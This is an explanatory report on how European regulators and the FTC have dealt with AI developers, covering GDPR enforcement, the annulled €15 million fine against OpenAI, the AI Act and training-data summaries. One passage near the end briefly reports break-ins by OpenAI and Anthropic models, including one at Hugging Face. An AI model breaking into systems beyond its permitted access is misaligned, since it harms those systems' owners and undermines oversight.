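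If the man had also written about his depression, legitimate interests would not be enough. The GDPR requires a further exception for information about health, religion, political opinions and some other subjects. One such exception covers information that people have "manifestly made public" themselves, but posting something where others can read it does not automatically meet that test.

That last point comes from a May 2024 report by the ChatGPT task force of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data regulators. The task force thought safeguards could help a developer pass the third part of the test, and suggested excluding sources such as public social media profiles and deleting or anonymising personal data before training. It also said that people are likely to believe ChatGPT's output about others, so OpenAI had to warn them that the output could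 be wrong, and still had to try to make it accurate. The task force gave only preliminary views and did not say whether OpenAI had passed.

The whole board gave a fuller answer in Opinion 28/2024, adopted that December at Ireland's request. It accepted that legitimate interests could justify training if the developer passed the three-part test. It also rejected the argument that a trained model never contains personal data. A model counts as anonymous only if people are very unlikely to extract someone's data from it, deliberately or by accident. A regulator can order a developer that trained a model unlawfully to delete the data or even the model. Again, the board did not apply the test to any particular company.

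The decisions since then have mostly concerned social networks. Meta paused its plan to train on Europeans' public posts in June 2024 after pressure from the Irish regulator, and went ahead in May 2025 with clearer notices and an easier way to object. That month, a court in Cologne refused a German consumer group's request to stop the training, provisionally accepting legitimate interests as the legal basis. X agreed to stop using posts to train the chatbot Grok after the Irish regulator took it to court in August 2024, according to Cross-Border Data Forum.

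These cases are only a partial guide to scraping. Meta can notify all its users before training on their posts, but a company that scrapes a forum usually cannot reach the people who posted there, so the Cologne ruling helps Meta much more than OpenAI. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interests for AI training, which would have been unnecessary if the existing law were clear.

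### A €15 million fine

The Garante finished its own investigation on 2 November 2024 and announced the result on 20 December. It fined OpenAI €15 million, about 1.6% of the company's worldwide revenue in 2023.

Of the €15 million fine, €9 million was for launching ChatGPT without a documented legal basis for training, an adequate privacy notice or an age check. Another €5.68 million was for running the publicity campaign without the Garante's agreement, almost 18 times the €320,000 for failing to report the leak to Italy. This gap makes more sense as a way to protect the regulator's authority than as punishment for harm to users, since the campaign was one of the conditions for lifting the ban.

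OpenAI's main defence was that the GDPR had not applied when it released ChatGPT. It said it had offered a free "research preview" and had not targeted Europeans, who found the service themselves. OpenAI completed its first draft assessment of its legal basis on 24 February 2023, almost three months after the launch. The Garante answered that OpenAI had chosen to offer a free website to the whole world, and that a company cannot wait for a product to succeed before obeying the law. That seems right, because otherwise a company could ignore the GDPR while it was collecting the most data with the least scrutiny.

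The Garante punished OpenAI for failing to choose a legal basis in time. It did not decide whether legitimate interests was a valid choice, and referred that question to Ireland's data regulator. It also referred the complaint about false statements, because ChatGPT was still making them. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period concerned.

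The Garante also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and websites to tell people how to object to the use of their data for training. OpenAI appealed, which put the campaign order on hold. In March 2025 a court in Rome also suspended the fine, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full €15 million.

### The Rome court annuls it

On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision because the wrong regulator had made it. Judge Damiana Colla did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law.

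Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a main office in the EU deals with one lead regulator, in the country where that office is, while a company with no EU office answers to the regulator in each country. The Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish office on 15 February 2024, 20 days after the Garante formally charged the company and almost nine months before it issued the fine.

The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before that date, and had to hand over only those that were continuing. Colla disagreed, relying on a 2019 opinion in which the European Data Protection Board said that pending cases should move to the new lead regulator. Although the opinion deals "mainly" with continuing breaches, Colla reasoned that "mainly" does not mean "only". Colla also thought that the Garante's distinction would split one case between two countries and force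 courts to study the breaches in detail before they could determine which regulator was in charge.

In *Establish, Then Escape?*, a detailed criticism published in June 2026, Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga argue that the judge took the case away from Italy without showing that Ireland could take it over, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). OpenAI had no Irish office when it launched ChatGPT, so they doubt that Ireland can punish what the company did then, and if they are right, nobody can. They add that other companies could avoid penalties in the same way. A dozen European regulators are investigating the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, whose owners have no EU office. If the owners opened one a month before the first fine, every pending case could collapse.

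Their worry about incentives is well founded, although there is no sign that OpenAI moved to Ireland to escape the Garante, since it had started the move before the leak. They may be too pessimistic about Ireland. Under the 2019 opinion, a transferred case continues under the new lead regulator, which would make little sense if that regulator could not finish it. But Cross-Border Data Forum found that by March 2026 no other European regulator had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch, so it is still untested whether a new lead regulator can finish such a case.

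The Garante could challenge the ruling only in Italy's highest court, on points of law. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) lists no appeal after the annulment. More than three years after the emergency order, OpenAI had paid nothing for the breaches the Garante found, and no court had ruled on whether its scraping was lawful.

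### Companies without a European office

The Garante has had more success against developers that cannot use the one-stop shop. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million because Replika had lacked a legal basis, a proper privacy notice and an age check in February 2023. It also found Replika's newer age checks inadequate and opened a second inquiry, into how Luka trained its model.

In July 2026 it fined Character.AI €158,000 for similar failings, including a late risk assessment and weak protection for children, according to Borsa Italiana's *AI: sanzione Garante Privacy per Character.AI* (2026). The company had also been late to appoint an EU representative, which the GDPR requires only of companies without an office in the EU. The fine was about 3% of Luka's.

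The Garante used its emergency power again in January 2025, against the two Chinese companies that run DeepSeek. The Garante (2026) notes that people had downloaded the chatbot millions of times within days. The companies had told the Garante, when it questioned them, that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The order against them was still in force in March 2026. OpenAI had negotiated and was back within a month, so the same power can lead to a quick settlement or a long exclusion, depending on how much the company wants to stay.

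### The American investigation

The FTC began investigating OpenAI over some of the same issues, but in private. The public learned of the investigation on 13 July 2023, when The Washington Post published the agency's 20-page demand for information.

The FTC asked whether OpenAI had used unfair or deceptive practices in handling personal data, or had harmed people's reputations through what ChatGPT wrote about them. Its demand contained 49 questions and 17 requests for documents. It covered the March leak, where and how OpenAI had obtained its training data, its testing before release, and complaints that its models had made false or disparaging statements about real people. Altman said it was disappointing that the demand had leaked, but that OpenAI would cooperate.

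In some ways the FTC asked for more than the Garante did, but its legal powers were narrower. No general American statute requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data, so OpenAI's failure to choose one before launch was not an offence in itself. The FTC would have had to prove deception or substantial injury to consumers. Its chair also could not order the service to stop, as Stanzione had done in Italy. The FTC would have needed to go to court or bring a lengthy case of its own.

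The FTC keeps companies' answers confidential during an investigation, while the Garante eventually published much of what OpenAI had told it, including the figure for public training data. In its July 2025 AI plan, the White House told the FTC to review investigations begun under President Biden to make sure they did not "unduly burden AI innovation". That September, the FTC sent OpenAI and six other companies separate questions about companion chatbots. It had not by then announced a complaint, settlement or closure in the 2023 case.

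## The EU AI Act: turning disclosure and testing into law

In early 2023, the EU was still negotiating a law on AI, so Italy used a general privacy law against ChatGPT. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the final version entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act requires developers to disclose some of what they train on and to test their most powerful models. The Commission could not enforce those duties until August 2026.

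### A draft organised by use

The 2021 draft regulated an AI system according to its "intended purpose", the use its supplier described in the instructions and advertising. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as ranking job applicants, marking exams or assessing borrowers. Suppliers of most other AI systems would have had few duties or none.

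Regulating an AI system by its intended purpose works for a program that only ranks job applicants, because its maker knows what customers will do with it. A general-purpose model such as GPT-4 has no single purpose. Suppose a recruitment company in Lyon had built a ranking tool on an American developer's model. The draft Act would have required the recruitment company to show that the training data were suitable, but only the developer knew what the data were. The developer would probably have had no obligations, because it had never advertised a recruitment tool.

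EU governments had noticed the problem before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. On 6 December, they adopted a negotiating position that would extend some high-risk duties to general-purpose systems and leave the Commission to settle the details later. ChatGPT's popularity made it harder to wait, because millions of people were now using a product that fitted none of the draft's high-risk categories.

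### Parliament against the three largest economies

On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament voted by 499 to 28 to regulate the developers of "foundation models" directly, regardless of how their customers used the models. Developers would have had to document their models, register them in an EU database, and work with independent experts to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Developers of generative models would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they trained on. This requirement was added to the draft late, according to an article carried by techyes.

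Parliament mainly argued that only the developer can inspect the training data or correct the model, and that a fault in the model affects every product built on it. If the law regulated only how models were used, small European companies would be responsible for American models they could not examine.

France, Germany and Italy, the EU's three largest economies, objected and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" in a joint paper in November 2023. Developers would publish a model card for each foundation model. There would be no sanctions at first for breaking the code, but the EU could add them later if companies kept breaking it. The governments argued that the risks came from how people used AI, not from the technology itself, and that rules for foundation models were untested. They also had companies to protect. France had Mistral, a seven-month-old developer whose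 advisers included a former French digital minister, and Germany had Aleph Alpha, which had just announced a funding round of about $500 million.

Their argument about uses fits the recruitment tool well but training data poorly, because developers who downloaded LAION-5B's images copied abuse material before anyone had used their models. The proposal also lacked a penalty, which was the main weakness of that summer's White House commitments.

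Negotiators reached a compromise late on 8 December, after three days of talks. Parliament got binding duties for all general-purpose developers, with fines. The three governments got a code as the main way to comply, lighter duties for open-source models, and compulsory testing only above a high threshold, which probably only GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra exceeded at the time. Less than three months later, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, and some members of Parliament complained that they had made concessions to protect an independent European rival to the American companies.

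### What developers have to do

| Duty | Who has to comply | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Document how the model was trained and tested | All, except most open-source developers | The Commission's AI Office, on request |
| Explain the model's abilities and limits | All, except most open-source developers | Companies that build on the model |
| Adopt a policy for following EU copyright law, including owners' opt-outs | All | The AI Office, on request |
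| Publish a summary of the training content | All | Everyone |
| Test the model, including by red-teaming, and reduce "systemic" risks | Developers of the most powerful models | The AI Office |
| Report serious incidents and secure the model against theft | Developers of the most powerful models | The AI Office |

The copyright duty covers any developer that offers a model in the EU. According to the Act's preamble, it applies even if the developer trained the model elsewhere. That would close the gap that defeated Getty's main claim in London. But a preamble cannot create a duty by itself, and a European court may not read the Act that way.

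The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks if training it took more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token, so a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens needs about

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

Meta trained the largest Llama 2, which had 70 billion parameters, on two trillion tokens, using about $8.4 \times 10^{23}$ operations, or one-twelfth of the Act's $10^{25}$ threshold. A year later, the largest Llama 3.1 had 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, which took about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations, nearly four times the threshold. Neither model would have reached the $10^{26}$ threshold in President Biden's order.

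A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will pass the threshold, and it can argue that the model is not dangerous. Developers can count operations before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. But as training methods improve, capable models can fall below the threshold. By the same formula, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took about a third of the threshold number of operations, although it outperformed the original GPT-4 on most tests. The Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk if it notices it.

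### Two measurements from 2023

The day after Parliament's vote, Stanford University researchers led by Rishi Bommasani published an estimate of how well developers already complied with its text. They found 22 requirements for foundation models and kept the 12 they could judge from public information. They scored ten developers from 0 to 4 on each, for a maximum of 48.

BLOOM, an open model from an international research project, scored highest with 36, which made it hard to argue that the requirements were impossible. GPT-4 scored 25, Meta's LLaMA 21 and Anthropic's Claude 7. Aleph Alpha came last with 5. Five months later, the German government opposed strict rules, partly on the company's behalf. Most developers lost points for saying little about copyright, energy use or how they had reduced risks. Parliament's text was only a draft, so the scores measured how much work each developer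 had left, not whether it was breaking the law.

That October an overlapping team published the first Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored ten developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how they had built their models, what the models could do, and how people used them. The mean score was 37. For 82 of the indicators, at least one developer had disclosed the information, so most of it was possible to disclose. According to The AI Downside's *What an AI Model Card Actually Tells You* (2026), no developer earned a point for disclosing the copyright or licence status of its training data. Meta came first with 54 for Llama 2, although it had refused to name the datasets, so a developer could rank high overall while withholding the information that writers cared about most.

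| Edition | Developers | Mean score | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Meta, 54 | Amazon, 12 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | BigCode, 85 | Adobe, 33 |
| December 2025 | 13 | About 40 | IBM, 95 | Midjourney and xAI, 14 |

Scores improved in 2024 largely because the method changed. The researchers invited developers to submit information, and several disclosed things they had never published. For the 2025 edition, the team rewrote many of the indicators and assessed a different group of companies. That explains some of the fall in scores, but probably not all of it, since Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18.

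### The code of practice

The Act does not specify how to test a model or what a copyright policy should contain. The Commission therefore asked independent experts to write a code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Clifford Chance's *Copyright compliance under the EU AI Act for GPAI model providers* (2025) explains that the code is voluntary. Developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while those that refuse must demonstrate compliance another way.

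Copyright owners disliked the drafts and complained that the third "sets the bar so low as to provide no meaningful assistance" to people trying to enforce their rights, according to Fortune (2025). Lawmakers who had negotiated the Act said the same draft had weakened the requirements for testing. By contrast, dozens of European companies, including Mistral, asked the Commission to delay the Act by two years.

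OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral all signed the final code. Meta refused, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both companies must still comply with the law, and Meta's refusal seems to have made little difference to what it disclosed. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, grades developers' summaries of their training content. Meta's summaries have the same grades as most of Anthropic's, a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

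### What is in force in December 2026

In June 2026 the EU adopted the "AI Omnibus", a set of amendments that postponed the rules on high-risk uses. EUbusiness's *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports the governments' final approval.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office's powers to enforce those duties; chatbots must tell users that they are not human |
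| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that make child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent |
| 2 August 2027 | Training summaries for models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems, postponed from August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, postponed from August 2027 |

The 2021 draft of the AI Act was almost entirely about high-risk uses, and those rules will now take effect last. The duties on general-purpose models, which the draft did not contain, are already enforceable. If a recruitment company in Lyon buys a biased ranking tool in 2026, the Act's main protections for job applicants will not yet apply, though older discrimination and data protection laws will.

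The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) presents the changes as help for companies that leaves the law's main provisions in place. The legal scholar Raposo, in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), considers them more cosmetic than real, because they gave companies more time without fixing what she regards as excessive demands on high-risk systems. According to Stan's *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (2026), industry called the wider deregulation drive too slow, while digital-rights groups said it went too far.

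The AI Office can now demand documents, test models itself, order changes and restrict a model's sale. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53. But the Office has far fewer people than the companies it supervises. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

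The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies had to explain how they followed copyright rules, and some developers of the most advanced models got questions about security, outside testing and monitoring. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the copyright requests went to companies that had not published a training summary or had not answered informal questions. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then fine the company for not replying.

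In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients of the EU AI Office's information requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Office wanted to know about the summer's break-ins by their models and had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents, partly because its duties mostly concern models on the EU market and one of the OpenAI models was still in testing.

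Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Euractiv reported that OpenAI had also notified the EU under the Act. Hungary has since proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading developers. As of early December, the Commission had announced no fines under the rules for general-purpose models.

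The prospect of fines seems to have changed developers' behaviour. Since August 2025, developers have had to publish summaries of training data for new models, but Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, found none from a leading developer in March 2026. OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.2 is dated 30 July 2026, three days before enforcement began and more than seven months after the model's release. The AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries by 7 August and 80 by early December, though it listed another 46 models that seemed to need one and had none. Some of the increase reflects new models, but the timing of OpenAI's summary is hard to explain without the deadline.

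### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-6 Astra

The three parts of the Commission's template for these summaries cover the amount and kind of data, its sources, and how the developer handled copyright opt-outs and illegal material. OpenAI completed it for one of its leading models in the seven-page *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated the day before the model's European release.

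The document is more informative than OpenAI's report on GPT-4. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and over a million hours each of audio and video. It also used material generated by three earlier models, which it names, and may have used people's ChatGPT conversations, depending on their settings. OpenAI names its web crawler, GPTBot, so website owners can block it. OpenAI says it used a US government list of piracy sites to help decide which websites to filter out.

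OpenAI discloses much less about its sources. The template calls for a list of the top 10% of domains the developer crawled, ranked by the amount of material each supplied. OpenAI names no domains and instead describes categories, such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals". When asked whether it has bought licences from copyright owners, it ticks "other", an option that is not in the Commission's template, instead of "yes" or "no".

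The list of public datasets also looks incomplete. A developer must name every "large" one, meaning any that makes up more than 3% of the public data it used in one category (text, images, audio or video). OpenAI says it used public datasets in all four categories but names only Common Crawl, for text. If no public image dataset exceeded 3% of the image total, OpenAI must have used at least 34 of them, because 33 would make up at most 99%. The same goes for audio and video. It seems more likely that OpenAI left out some large datasets than that it used so many small ones in each category.

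OpenAI says its own crawling ran from roughly March 2013 to May 2026, but the company was founded in December 2015 and announced GPTBot in 2023. Either some of the pages came from somebody else's crawl, or the dates refer to something other than collection. OpenAI does not explain which.

Website owners can learn from OpenAI's summary how to block GPTBot in future, but novelists can learn almost nothing about whether OpenAI trained on their books. Readers also can't tell whether the company checked its images for abuse material, because OpenAI writes only that its measures "may include" matching against known illegal files. The AI Accountability Lab gave the summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, which seems fair. The lab's researchers want more disclosure and chose usefulness as a criterion themselves, but the template plainly requires domain names, and OpenAI left them out.

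Even a complete answer might not have helped the writers whose books are in Books3. According to the sizes in Meta's LLaMA paper, the model's two book collections together made up about 2% of its training data, below the 3% at which a developer has to name a dataset. Meta voluntarily disclosed its use of Books3 in February 2023, and the EU might still not require it to.

### Cost, vagueness and trade secrets

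Developers object first to the work involved. A large developer has collected data from millions of websites over a decade, and an exact account would take time. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) reduces this work somewhat by letting smaller companies list fewer domains and letting developers of older models leave gaps if they explain them.

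Blankvoort and colleagues reply that small open-source teams managed it before the large developers did. Pleias, a French start-up, and Apertus, a Swiss public project, have the best grades in the Dublin tracker. Aleph Alpha, last in the Stanford study, now has an A+ for transparency. The comparison is a little unfair, because some of these teams chose open data so that others could check it, and had the records from the start. But a company that can train GPT-6 Astra has the resources to sort a list of domains by size. It probably worries more about lawsuits, such as the one Reddit filed against Anthropic in 2025 over alleged scraping. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found nothing about scraped domains in Anthropic's summary. The risk of being sued is not a good reason to weaken the rule, because one of the rule's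 stated purposes is to help owners enforce their rights.

The complaint about vagueness has more merit. The Act requires a "sufficiently detailed" summary. The Commission's notice says the domain list should be in "summarised narrative form", but the template asks for an actual list. MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about what the 10% rule covers. The size bands are also very wide. Maynard, who compares the summaries, found that the one for a three-billion-parameter model gives the same size band for text, "more than 10 trillion tokens", as those for Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.5. Open Future, whose proposals influenced the template, says in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission replaced exact figures with these broad ranges.

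The rules on testing are harder to make precise. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, points out that developers still partly decide for themselves what "safe" means and when they have tested enough. She proposes a public list of these choices so that the Office could compare them across companies. The Commission could fix the domain rule with a sentence, but nobody yet knows how much testing a new model needs, so requiring developers to explain their choices would probably stay useful longer than setting fixed requirements.

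The third objection is that training data are a trade secret. Reuters' *EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* (2024) calls them "one of the industry's most closely guarded secrets". A developer may have spent years learning which sources improve a model and in what proportions. The Commission largely accepted this objection. Under its template, developers do not have to disclose the exact mix of sources or the details of how they cleaned the data, and they have to disclose very little about licensed data. The argument is much weaker for domain names, because rivals crawl the same public web and a site's owner can often see visits from OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, in the site's records, though not whether OpenAI trained on what it collected.

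Some researchers doubt that more detail about datasets would achieve much. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that a list of contents leaves out the practices, standards and reasons that shaped a system. LAION-5B supports this view, since making it public did not ensure a proper check before release. The AI Office checks whether a summary is complete, but it does not check for authors whether a developer used a particular work.

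The Commission's notice recommends a better remedy for individual owners, which is that developers answer when an owner asks whether they scraped a particular website and trained on its contents. Each owner would learn only about their own site, so rivals would gain very little. At present, developers can decline to answer.
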